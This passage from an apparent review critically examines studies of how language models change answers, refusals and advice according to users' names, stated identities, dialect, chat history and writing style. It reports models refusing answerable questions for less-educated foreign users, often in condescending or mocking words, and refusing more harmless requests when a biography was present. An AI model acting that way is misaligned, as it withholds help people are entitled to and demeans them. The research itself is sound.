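The same study also ran a small test of stated identity, in which the stored profile read "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." or only "I live in Canada." Across 12 tasks, the harm ratings for the stated profile correlated at 0.98 with those for names, so the tasks with higher ratings for one cue tended to have higher ratings for the other. It is unclear which cue had the larger effect. According to the text, the stated profile drew lower ratings, but the accompanying chart appears to show the opposite, with a scale that runs to 0.7% for the stated profile and 0.25% for names. The two sets of ratings also came from differently worded questions,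 which makes their sizes hard to compare.

### Biographies

A biography gives the model much more information than a name does. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) placed short first-person biographies before multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from the SciQ science test and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from the first half of 2024. GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies when asked for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", with some requests adding "and speaks poor English".

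In the most controlled comparison, the biographies described users from the US or Iran with high or low education, and each pair that differed in education had the same hobbies and very similar wording. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
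| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

The right answer to a science question doesn't depend on who asks it, so Claude's 69.3% accuracy for the less educated Iranian user is a fault. Describing the user as less educated lowered Claude's accuracy by only 2.4 points for the American but 25.5 points for the Iranian, so the two traits together lowered it far more than either did alone. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed with these biographies.

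Every biography lowered Llama's science scores by 12 to 23 points, and the score was lower for the educated American than for the uneducated one. Prejudice against less educated users can't explain that pattern, so much of the loss must have come from the presence of a biography or something in its wording.

The study's other biographies also suggest that wording matters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted six from the web pages of real PhD students. With these, Llama scored between 89% and 91% on SciQ, slightly above its score with no biography. With another set of low-education biographies, Claude scored about 80% for Iranian users, and GPT-4, which had seemed unaffected, fell from 96% to between 93% and 94% for users from all three countries tested. Claude's accuracy dropped for less educated foreign users in both sets, but the size of the drop depended on the biography's wording.

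All three models also did significantly worse on TruthfulQA when the biography described a non-native speaker with poor English than when there was no biography. On SciQ, only Claude and Llama did worse, and the evidence was weaker.

Part of Claude's loss came from refusing to answer, since a refusal counted as a failure to give the right answer. Averaged over both tests, these are the percentages of questions that each model refused:

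| User described | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| US, high education | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| US, low education | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, high education | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, low education | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused less educated Americans slightly less often than it refused users with no biography, so low education alone did not trigger refusals. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the refusals either, because Claude often answered the same questions correctly for other users. The researchers read Claude's refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. One reply contained the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English".

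Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They didn't compare the models before and after that training, so this remains a guess.

### Describing poor English and writing it

In those experiments, the biography mentioned poor English, but the questions were in standard English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested requests that were themselves less fluent. They took real requests for writing help in Chinese, had a model translate them into English at several levels of skill, and gave a sample of 5,000 translations to 34 open-weight models. They scored each request from 1 to 4 on aspects of fluency such as vocabulary and grammar. Each extra point on a single aspect was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to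 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. By comparison, they estimate that making a model ten times larger adds about 0.21 points.

The models rarely copied users' spelling or grammar mistakes, but they tended to match weaknesses in a request's vocabulary and organization. This is unfortunate for people who use a chatbot because they find it hard to write well in English.

Some of the loss probably comes from the requests themselves rather than from how the models treat non-native speakers. Content, meaning how relevant and developed the ideas are, was among the aspects with the largest effects, and a request with vague ideas gives a model less information. Human raters scored how well the translations preserved the original meaning at 4.13 out of 5, so some meaning was lost. The ratings of the answers are also rough, because they came from another model whose scores correlated at 0.55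 with human ones.

If the loss comes from a biography, deleting the biography removes it, but a user whose requests are unclear has to make them clearer, whatever the model knows or guesses about the user.

### Newer models and familiar names

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 are now several generations old. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether current models still respond to a stored identity that is irrelevant to the task. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 the identities of 280 users, each through an email address and a short memory file. The users were split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the US public.

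When the user was a well-known AI figure, Claude estimated its chance of solving a hard problem as 1.5 percentage points lower than it did for the general public, and it graded the same chatbot replies 0.11 points lower out of 10. Invented employees of the same organizations caused smaller shifts in the same direction. The average rate of outright refusals barely changed, but replies were more suspicious or less helpful for some people than for others. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident that they would act as they said when the user was one well-known AI researcher than when the user was an ordinary person.

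Zhong and colleagues varied the user's fame and employer rather than race, education or nationality, so their results can't show whether the gaps that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found still exist. Their results do show that newer models still react to irrelevant facts about the user. The effects may be weaker on questions with clear answers. In small pilot tests, Zhong and colleagues found no effect on several such tasks, where the model already scored near the maximum. A current model may also score near the maximum on SciQ.

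In the same study, when the memory file described an unknown user as someone who tests Claude for misbehavior, Claude's confidence fell as much as it did for famous researchers, and sometimes more. But for some of these users, Claude's written reasoning mentioned who they were in 25% of responses, compared with under 1% in the main experiment. If the same holds for demographic traits, developers who read a model's reasoning will notice reactions to stated identities more easily than reactions to inferred ones.

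### A stated race against a dialect

Haq and Saldías tested two small open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. They collected 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Collectivist anarchism could also be seen as", and asked the models to respond to each in one sentence. They varied only the instruction before each fragment. The plain version was "Write a short one-sentence response to this prompt". The versions with a stated identity added an opening such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this". The AAE version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and another version was in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

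Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusals, out of 2,201 requests of each kind, are listed below. A refusal is "hard" if Gemma said outright that it could not or would not answer.

| Instruction | Refusals | Share refused | Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE, no biography | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
| AAE, no biography | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish, no biography | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |
| SAE, "White" biography | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
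| SAE, "Singaporean" biography | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
| SAE, "Black" biography | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |

Haq and Saldías estimate that stating a Black identity rather than a White one raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between the fragments. In the raw counts, the odds of refusal were 56% higher. They also report a 400% increase in the odds, based on a statistical model that gives each fragment its own baseline, but that figure makes the gap sound larger than it was.

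Refusals fell from 28.9% with the Black biography to 5.4% with African American English (AAE). Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning a way around a model's safety training. They argue that safety training makes models respond to words like "Black" but not to dialect, so people who write in dialect get more answers but less protection from negative content.

### What the biography did

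The refusal counts don't support that argument for AAE. Gemma refused slightly more requests in AAE than in plain SAE, so the dialect itself didn't reduce refusals. Refusals fell because the AAE version had no biography.

Compared with the plain instruction, the White biography raised refusals by 16.2 points, and changing "White" to "Black" raised them by another 8.2. About two thirds of the Black biography's total effect therefore appeared without any mention of being Black. The biography also gave a gender and a job, and no version gave these without a race, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The phrase "I need help with this" is an unlikely cause, because the AAE and Singlish versions contained something similar. Other evidence also suggests that biographies in general raise refusals. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) found that a neutral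 description of a user's job and hobbies alone made several newer models refuse more harmless tasks.

Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were hard refusals. Most of the rest were replies such as "please provide the full prompt", which is a reasonable response to half a sentence. Haq and Saldías count these as refusals because the user didn't get the sentence they asked for, and because Gemma gave fewer such replies to the same fragments without a biography. Their count is a fair measure of inconvenience but weak evidence about safety training. If the word "Black" had set off a safety filter, the Black biography should have produced the most hard refusals, but it produced 7 and the White biography produced 15.

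A simpler explanation is that a biography makes Gemma more conversational. One of its answers to a user presented as a Black sales executive ended "Good luck with your sales work." A more conversational model may be more likely to ask what the user meant. This would explain why all three biographies increased refusals, but not why the Black user's biography increased them most.

The dialect results also rest on a single instruction per dialect, repeated before every fragment, while the fragments themselves stayed in Wikipedia's English. Thousands of responses can show precisely how Gemma reacts to one AAE instruction, but they are weak evidence about AAE in general. Part of that instruction, "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", looks like a typing error rather than dialect. The Singlish instruction reduced refusals to 0.8%, compared with 4.5% for plain SAE, but it also asked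 for an "answer" instead of a "response", which may have made the task clearer.

### Whether dialect drew harsher answers

To measure negative content, Haq and Saldías used a classifier that estimates the probability that a text shows negative regard for the people it describes. They subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text so that a grim subject wouldn't raise the model's score. With no biography, answers to the AAE instruction scored 0.006 higher than answers to plain SAE, and answers to the Singlish instruction scored 0.016 higher. With a biography, answers to the Black and Singaporean versions scored 0.005 and 0.008 lower than answers to the White version.

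These differences are small, and a user would be unlikely to notice one in a single answer. The researchers also acknowledge that refusals complicate the comparison between biographies and dialects. They didn't score refused requests, and Gemma refused most often on politics and religion. The scores for the Black biography therefore leave out many of the most contentious fragments, while the scores for AAE include most of them. The statistical model adjusts for differences between fragments, but it can't make up for the missing answers.

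A more negative answer isn't necessarily worse, either. One fragment concerned a former congressman who had gone to prison. An answer that mentions prison is harsher than one that mentions "legal troubles", but also more informative. The responses Haq and Saldías list don't support their claim that dialect drew blunter answers to this fragment. Gemma's answers to both the AAE writer and the user with the White biography mentioned prison, and Qwen's bluntest answer, about a corruption conviction, was to the plain SAE instruction.

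They make a similar claim about quality, which they measured by how closely each answer resembled the Wikipedia text. They write in the abstract that dialect prompts produced closer matches than SAE prompts. This is true of Singlish, which scored 0.007 above plain SAE, but not of AAE, which scored 0.003 below it. Resemblance to Wikipedia is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a friendly closing remark lowers the score without making the answer less true.

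The gap between the stated races is better supported, but it comes from one model and one rather unnatural opening sentence. The Black and White biographies differed by one word, the fragments were the same, and the refusal rates were 28.9% and 20.7%, respectively. The results don't fit a general penalty for stating a minority identity, because Gemma refused the Singaporean user slightly less often than the White one.

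A model can describe a group warmly and still serve its members badly, so the direction of the gap does not necessarily conflict with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models described African Americans favorably when a prompt named their race. Tonneau and colleagues also found that different cues for the same group can lead to different conclusions, so neither result justifies a general rule about stated identity or dialect.

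### Disclosing or withholding an identity

In these experiments, adding a biography to a factual question usually improved accuracy little, if at all, and sometimes reduced it substantially. With no biography, GPT-4 and Claude scored within half a point of their best result on SciQ. There were some exceptions on TruthfulQA, where Claude scored 82.2% for a male Chinese PhD student, compared with 78.2% for a user who disclosed nothing. Giving only a first name lowered accuracy very little. Accuracy fell most when users disclosed both low education and a foreign background or, for Gemma, when they described themselves in almost any way.

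But these experiments were unlikely to find benefits from disclosure, because the researchers chose questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user. A model may need to know who the user is to help them explain a diagnosis to their family. Users can sometimes say what they need without revealing their identity, such as by asking for simple wording instead of saying that they left school early. This seems sensible, though none of these studies tested whether it avoids the loss in accuracy.

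Users can also disclose an identity without stating it in the current message. ChatGPT's memory feature was on by default when Eloundou and colleagues studied it, so a user who mentioned their background once may still be disclosing it months later. Some coding tools also give the model the user's email address automatically. Dialect and fluency are part of the message itself. Haq and Saldías never combined a biography with a dialect, so their results don't cover users who state a Black identity in AAE.

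If the Black and White users in the Gemma experiment had both dropped their biographies, both would have had far fewer refusals, and the model would have had no stated race to treat differently. The model would not have changed, and the gap would have remained among users whose profiles still mentioned race. Users also face unequal pressure to hide their identities. Including a biography lowered Claude 3 Opus's score on the science questions by 1.5 points for an educated American and by 26.3 points for a less educated Iranian.

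## Health, pay and legal advice when the same group is signalled in different ways

Few people describe themselves to a chatbot, but a long chat reveals a good deal about them. A user might ask for a recipe, complain about a landlord and then ask what salary to request, and the model processes the whole exchange before it answers. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether conversations like these change the answers to later, unrelated questions.

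### Real conversations before factual questions

The conversations came from PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,400 people talked to 21 language models and reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. Some participants chose their topic, while others had to discuss their values or something controversial. Kearney and colleagues placed each of the 8,011 conversations before each of more than 500 questions and gave the combined prompts to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

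In one question, a user asked whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache. In another, the user described a job offer, a city, a degree and some work experience, and asked what starting salary to request. The rest concerned legal rights, eligibility for government benefits and politically charged facts, such as whether bans on assault weapons reduce mass shootings. The right answers shouldn't depend on who is asking, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions. The models had to answer salary questions with a single number and all others with yes or no.

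The researchers calculated two scores for each group of users. The sensitivity score is the percentage of questions on which a model's answers to that group differed significantly from its answers to a reference group (White users for ethnicity, men for gender). The bias score shows whether the differences lean one way across the questions on a subject. Suppose a model advises Black users to see a doctor significantly more often than White users on three of ten medical questions, and less often, by the same amount, on another three. Its sensitivity score for Black users is 60%, but its bias score is about zero.

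On some subjects, more than half the questions drew significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. A significant difference could still be tiny, because the researchers measured the probability of "yes" rather than counting changed answers. With their threshold, about 5% of questions would show a significant difference by chance, so the scores of 10 to 20% for non-binary users are weaker evidence of sensitivity than they appear.

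The bias scores pointed in several directions:

| Subject | Compared with White users | Compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Lower for non-White and mixed users | Higher for women (Llama 3) and non-binary users (Qwen3) |
| Medical | Non-White users sent to the doctor more often, mixed users less often | Non-binary users sent less often (Qwen3) |
| Legal | More favorable answers for Black users, less favorable for mixed users (Qwen3) | More favorable for women and non-binary users (Llama 3) |
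| Benefits | Weaker pattern than for gender | Women and non-binary users told less often that they qualify |
| Political facts | More liberal answers for Hispanic users, more conservative for Black users | More liberal for women and non-binary users |

Several of these differences favor the minority group. Others are hard to classify, because an extra trip to the doctor may be better care or a waste of time. The scores are also hard to classify because they measure consistency rather than correctness. The average differences were small. The largest pay gap between any group and its reference group was just over $400 a year.

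The two models' biases tended to run in the same direction on medical (correlation 0.68) and political (0.81) questions but in opposite directions on legal ones (−0.52). A user who learned how one model responds to people like them could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

It is also unclear how much these results reflect race. Most Black participants in PRISM came from Africa, and most participants from Africa were Black, so the analysis can't separate race from region. Kearney and colleagues also didn't remove conversations in which people stated their identity. They controlled for whether a conversation was unguided, about values or about something controversial, but not for its specific topic.

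### What people had been talking about

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) largely repeated the experiment with three other models, including Qwen3.6 27B, and added 26,521 conversations from a second dataset. Where groups differed significantly in recommended pay, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations from two individual conversations could differ by $20,000.

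The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. The models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgeting or looking for work. They were also more likely to tell users to see a doctor after conversations about pets, though nobody has explained why.

Like hedging, the topic of a conversation can create a gap between groups without the model inferring anything about users' identities. Younger participants talked more about job searches, which helps explain why they got slightly lower pay recommendations in this study. Kearney and colleagues, using different models, had found lower recommendations for older users. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess the demographics of PRISM users from their conversations, it beat the strategy of always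 naming the most common group on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency.

Topic leaves much of the variation unexplained, though. Gemma 3 12B's salary recommendations for two PRISM users differed by an average of $1,494 when the users shared both a demographic group and a topic, $1,508 when they shared only the topic, and $1,678 when they shared only the group. Changing the topic therefore added about $180, and changing the group added $14, to a difference of nearly $1,500 that came from something else in the conversations.

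### Four signals for the same group

A conversation carries so much besides identity that it may be a poor test of identity. Tonneau and colleagues compared it directly with the other common tests. They expanded 501 of the health, pay and legal questions to 14,440 by varying symptoms, jobs and cities, and then signalled that the user was Black or White, and male or female, in four ways:

- a first name, in a memory line such as "User name is Tyrone", with names from three published lists
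- a statement, in a memory line such as "User is a Black male"
- an earlier conversation by a Black or White American, from either of two datasets
- a translation of the request into AAE, which signals race but not gender

GPT-5 nano wrote the translations, and a native speaker of AAE checked every component. The researchers combined the components into 14.8 million prompts and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2.

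Their first measure starts from the shift that a cue produces. If a model recommends a doctor for a fever 70% of the time with no cue and 74% of the time with a Black name, the shift is +4 percentage points. Here are some invented shifts for three requests:

| Request | Black name | White name | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Fever | +4 | +5 | +9 |
| Bruising | +6 | +7 | +5 |

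The correlation between two columns x and y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the columns' averages. For the Black name, the distances from the average of 4 are −2, 0 and 2. For AAE, the distances from the average of 5 are −4, 4 and 0. The correlation is therefore 8 / √(8 × 32), or 0.5. The two name columns correlate perfectly, at 1, because they rise together from request to request.

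In the real data, the shifts for Black and White users under the same cue correlated at about 0.98, while the shifts for a single group under different cues correlated at about 0.66. A Black name therefore changed the answers in much the same way as a White name did, and rather differently from a statement that the user was Black. AAE resembled the other cues least, with an average correlation of about 0.49. The choice of name list hardly mattered, as the shifts from the three lists correlated at about 0.99 even though the lists had few names in common.

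Part of the 0.98 probably reflects the format of the cues. Every name appeared in the same kind of memory line, and adding such a line may change a model's answers whatever the name is. Similarly, adding any biography made Gemma refuse more often in Haq and Saldías's experiment. Dialect doesn't contribute to the 0.98, because plain SAE was the baseline and there was no White dialect to compare with AAE.

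A high correlation between groups does not mean that a model treats them equally. In the invented table, the White name gets one point more than the Black name on every request, yet the correlation is 1. To test for equal treatment, Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups' average outcomes.

### Gaps that change direction

The researchers divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means parity. For each of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, they calculated this ratio separately for seven or eight cues, counting each name list and each set of conversations as its own cue. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one pair of cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with confidence intervals that didn't overlap, meaning the model favored Black users under one cue and White users under another. The same comparison of women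 and men also produced reversals in eight of the nine combinations.

Most of these gaps are small. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratios comparing Black users with White users ranged from 0.959 to 1.024, depending on the cue. If White users got a "yes" 30 times in 100, Black users would get one about 29 to 31 times.

The cues moved the answers more than the groups did. When the researchers reran GPT-5.2 on a small sample of salary requests, its average recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the cue. In the main experiment, its average for Black users was never more than 1.8% above its average for White users under the same cue, which is less than $1,700. (The sample had only 150 prompts for each cue, so some of the $12,000 range may come from differences in the jobs.)

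Tonneau and colleagues estimated how often an audit with a single cue would mislead by comparing the result from each cue with the majority result across all cues. Single-cue results differed from the majority in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The researchers conclude that a single-cue audit would get the direction of the gap wrong in a quarter to a third of cases.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The majority result may itself be wrong, and not every disagreement was a reversal, because a cue also counted as disagreeing if it showed parity when the majority showed a gap. The majority was also weighted toward names, since three name lists that behave almost identically were counted separately. This may be partly why names rarely disagreed with the majority, while dialect did so in six of the nine combinations. For a user who reveals their race mainly through dialect,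 the dialect result is the one that matters, even when it differs from the majority.

### Inferred race and everything else in a cue

Tonneau and colleagues suggest two reasons why cues for the same group have different effects. The first is that models don't recognize the group equally well from each cue. The researchers showed each model the same prompts again and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or Unknown. These are the percentages of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black":

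| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo-2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| AAE | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Name (three lists) | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 to 35.6 |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With no cue at all, Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 classified nearly every user as White, while GPT-5.2 usually chose Unknown.

A model's guess about a user's race predicted its advice better than the race the cue was meant to convey. For the same job, GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more in pay when it had classified the user as Black rather than White. Llama 3.1 was 5 percentage points more likely to recommend medical care to users it had classified as Black. The GPT-5.2 result is uncertain because an analysis with more controls gave a similar figure that was not statistically significant. Also, a model that names a race when asked may not be making that guess while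 it gives advice.

The second reason is that a cue can also change other features of the prompt. Including an earlier conversation made the prompt four to seven times as long and raised its reading level from roughly grade 6 to grade 11. Reading level is an estimate of school grade based on the length of words and sentences. AAE lowered it by about two thirds of a grade. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model, though not always in the same direction. For each extra grade, OLMo-2 recommended $400 more and GPT-5.2 recommended $254 less.

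OLMo-2 is the clearest case of wording affecting advice without any sign that the model had inferred a race. It never classified an AAE writer as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It answered "yes" to AAE requests about 4% more often than to the same requests in SAE on one yes-or-no task, and about 8% more often on the other. The salaries it recommended were 8% lower for AAE requests.

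Reading level explains very little of that pay gap. At $400 a grade, a difference of two thirds of a grade accounts for less than $300. Some other feature of the wording must matter more, and it may not be the grammar. The AAE versions used a city's nickname where an established one existed, such as Chi-Town for Chicago, and a model may recommend a different salary if it identifies the city less reliably.

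OLMo-2's answers about race don't rule out that it had racial associations with AAE. Hofmann and colleagues used matched guise tests to reveal stereotypes in models without asking them to name a race. But if wording alone can lower a salary recommendation, a user can't avoid the lower figure just by keeping the model from guessing their race.

### Six cues in seven models

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They tested seven models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 1,666 questions and collected 10.5 million responses. The questions included 500 from Kearney and colleagues, medical claims to judge as true or false, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute.

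They signalled gender, ethnicity or age with a name, a statement or an earlier conversation. Names and statements appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions the software gives the model before the user's message. The conversations came from real people or from a language model imitating them.

With eight sets of questions and three traits, there were 24 chances to find a difference between groups. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in one of the 24, real conversations in nine, and statements in the user's message in 20. These are some of the gaps, averaged over the models, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant:

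| Cue | Sent to a doctor, Black minus White | Agreement with Reddit's verdict, Black minus White | Recommended salary, age 55+ minus age 18–34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the user | +8.9 points* | −4.0 points* | +$7,849* |
| Statement in the system prompt | +5.3 points* | −1.1 points* | +$5,286* |
| Real conversation | +1.3 points* | +1.2 points* | −$177 |
| Generated conversation | −0.3 points | −0.1 points | +$276 |
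| Name given by the user | −0.1 points | +0.1 points | +$58 |
| Name in the system prompt | +0.2 points | −0.1 points | +$78 |

An audit that used only names would have found no differences in any of these columns. When users stated their age, the models suggested salaries thousands of dollars higher for older users, even though the salary questions already specify the applicant's experience. On the Reddit disputes, the models agreed with the forum less often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were White, but more often after conversations by Black users than after conversations by White users.

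Results for non-binary users also depend on how gender is signalled. When users stated their gender in the message, the models advised non-binary users to see a doctor 5.1 percentage points more often than men. After real conversations, the difference was not significant. Kearney and colleagues had found that Qwen3 gave non-binary users this advice less often.

Weeber and colleagues think statements have such large effects because a model responds to them as requests to take the information into account. People don't usually mention their race when asking about a headache unless they think it matters. An audit based on statements may therefore exaggerate what happens to people who never mention their identity. This is a milder version of the problem with the "keep in mind" prompts that Kantharuban and colleagues used.

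The results for real conversations are weaker than their statistical significance suggests. The researchers used only five conversations for each group and didn't control for topic. Advice can vary a lot from one conversation to another, so a difference between two groups could easily reflect what those ten people happened to discuss. Collecting more responses to the same ten conversations doesn't solve this.

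Weeber and colleagues also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. These are compatible with the 0.66 that Tonneau and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, which agree partly because the questions are the same. A model that sends people to the doctor for a long fever but not for a brief headache will mostly do so whatever the cue. Tonneau and colleagues compared how far each cue moved the answers from the baseline, which leaves out the agreement that comes from the questions.

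### An audit that found no gap

Some experiments have compared stated identities with names and found no clear difference between groups with either. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, descriptions of patients in pain that either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name. They had predicted that names would expose a bias that explicit labels hide, but none of 1,386 comparisons in the main study was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Average pain ratings for different patients were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale.

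The evidence on opioids is less precise. In a smaller study of four models, Young and Matthews couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. The study also used patients described by someone else, so the results may not apply to users who ask for advice themselves.

Model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

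Young and Matthews also recommend checking how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is run again. If 10% of answers change on an identical rerun, a 10% change after swapping a name is no evidence that the name had any effect. Many audits leave out this check.

### Which effect a user could escape

The effects of race and gender in these experiments depended on the cue, the task and the model, so neither was a fixed penalty that a user could avoid with the right self-presentation. If a user of OLMo-2 switched from AAE to SAE, the model would probably recommend a higher salary but advise them to see a doctor slightly less often. On average across the models that Weeber and colleagues tested, a Black user who stopped mentioning their race would remove a cue with a large effect on medical advice, but hiding their name would change very little.

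Removing one cue also leaves the others in place. None of these experiments combined cues, so they can't show what happens when someone stops stating their race but still writes in AAE from an account with a long history. The model may already have inferred something from the rest of the conversation, and telling it that the inference is wrong may not undo it.

Starting a new chat with the memory feature off easily removes the influence of earlier conversations. In the models Neplenbroek and colleagues tested, having a conversation history made a much larger difference than the user's demographic group did. If everyone started a new chat and typed the same question, the model would have no basis for treating them differently. In practice, people word their questions differently. Neither Kearney and colleagues nor Neplenbroek and colleagues could measure the effect of wording, because each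 team gave every user the same question.

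## Gender-associated writing style in requests for work documents

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) kept the task fixed and varied how the user asked for it to test whether language models write different emails and job applications for people whose style is more common among women. They conclude that models do, and that users can't easily avoid the effect by presenting themselves differently.

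Van Koevering and Field started with 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. The softened version had more of the features that linguists have associated with women: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" or "our" in place of direct demands. The direct version had fewer of these features, more assertive verbs and shorter statements. They then gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all of which are now old.

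One pair asks for an email about a mid-year review:

- Direct: "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team"
- Softened: "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team"

The response to the direct request contained only the email. The response to the softened request began "I'd be happy to help you compose an email" and suggested starting with a basic structure before giving a draft.

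Many rewrites went further than this. One user asked for a better cover letter for a sailing instructor. The softened request begins "I was just thinking, maybe we could work together to sort of polish" and includes two tag questions. It also asks for a "more engaging" letter and calls the instructor "her", neither of which was in the original. An engaging letter will probably be less formal whoever asks for it, and "her" makes the instructor's gender explicit. GPT-4 was following instructions to use more pronouns, including "she" and "her".

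Van Koevering and Field had people check samples of the rewrites. For 57 of the 60 rewrites checked, most raters said the original task was preserved. But the softened requests were rated less realistic, at 3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for the direct requests and 4.37 for real WildChat requests. The softened email requests averaged nine hedges and the direct ones three, while only about 5% of real WildChat prompts contained any. The models may therefore be reacting partly to odd or overloaded requests that few people of any gender would write.

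### Plainer documents, but rarely shorter ones

The researchers scored the responses with standard formulas. The main one, Flesch Reading Ease, is

readability = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier text. A related formula converts the same two quantities into a US school grade. The formality score rises with the share of nouns and similar words and falls with the share of verbs and pronouns.

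Readability showed the most consistent difference. All four models wrote more readable emails after softened requests. For job applications, the difference was clear in GPT-4, Gemma and Llama but weak in Mistral. For resignation letters, it was clear only in Llama, though 27 requests are too few to detect a small effect.

The abstract also describes the responses as shorter, but the data barely support this. Word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, one of twelve combinations of model and document type. It did not differ significantly in a similar experiment on GPT-4 with names added.

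Formality scores are reported only for GPT-4. Its emails scored 60.2 after softened requests and 63.1 after direct ones, and its job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7, respectively. Both differences are statistically significant. For resignation letters, the main text reports a significant difference, but the appendix gives a p-value of 0.24, which is not significant.

Two other measures, politeness and the confidence of the writing, showed no significant difference in any type of document, even though the softened requests were at least seven times as polite as the direct ones. Van Koevering and Field infer that models already fit a document's politeness to its purpose, regardless of how politely the user asked.

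Part of the difference in readability and formality may come from text outside the documents. The researchers appear to have scored whole responses, including openings like "I'd be happy to help you", which a user would leave out when copying an email into a mail program. These openings use short words and many pronouns, so they make a response score as more readable and less formal even if the email is the same.

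### Names to sign off with

To compare style with a more explicit sign of gender, Van Koevering and Field added the instruction "Sign off as" and a name to each request. They used the ten most common women's names and the ten most common men's names in the 1990 US census. These are GPT-4's average results:

| Document and measure | Softened, woman's name | Softened, man's name | Direct, woman's name | Direct, man's name |
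|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, words | 193 | 210 | 212 | 212 |
| Email, readability | 52.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.7 |
| Email, school grade | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Job application, words | 281 | 287 | 285 | 283 |
| Job application, readability | 34.2 | 34.4 | 31.0 | 30.4 |
| Job application, school grade | 13.4 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

The name had no significant effect on any measure. Style significantly affected readability and grade in both types of document, but not word count.

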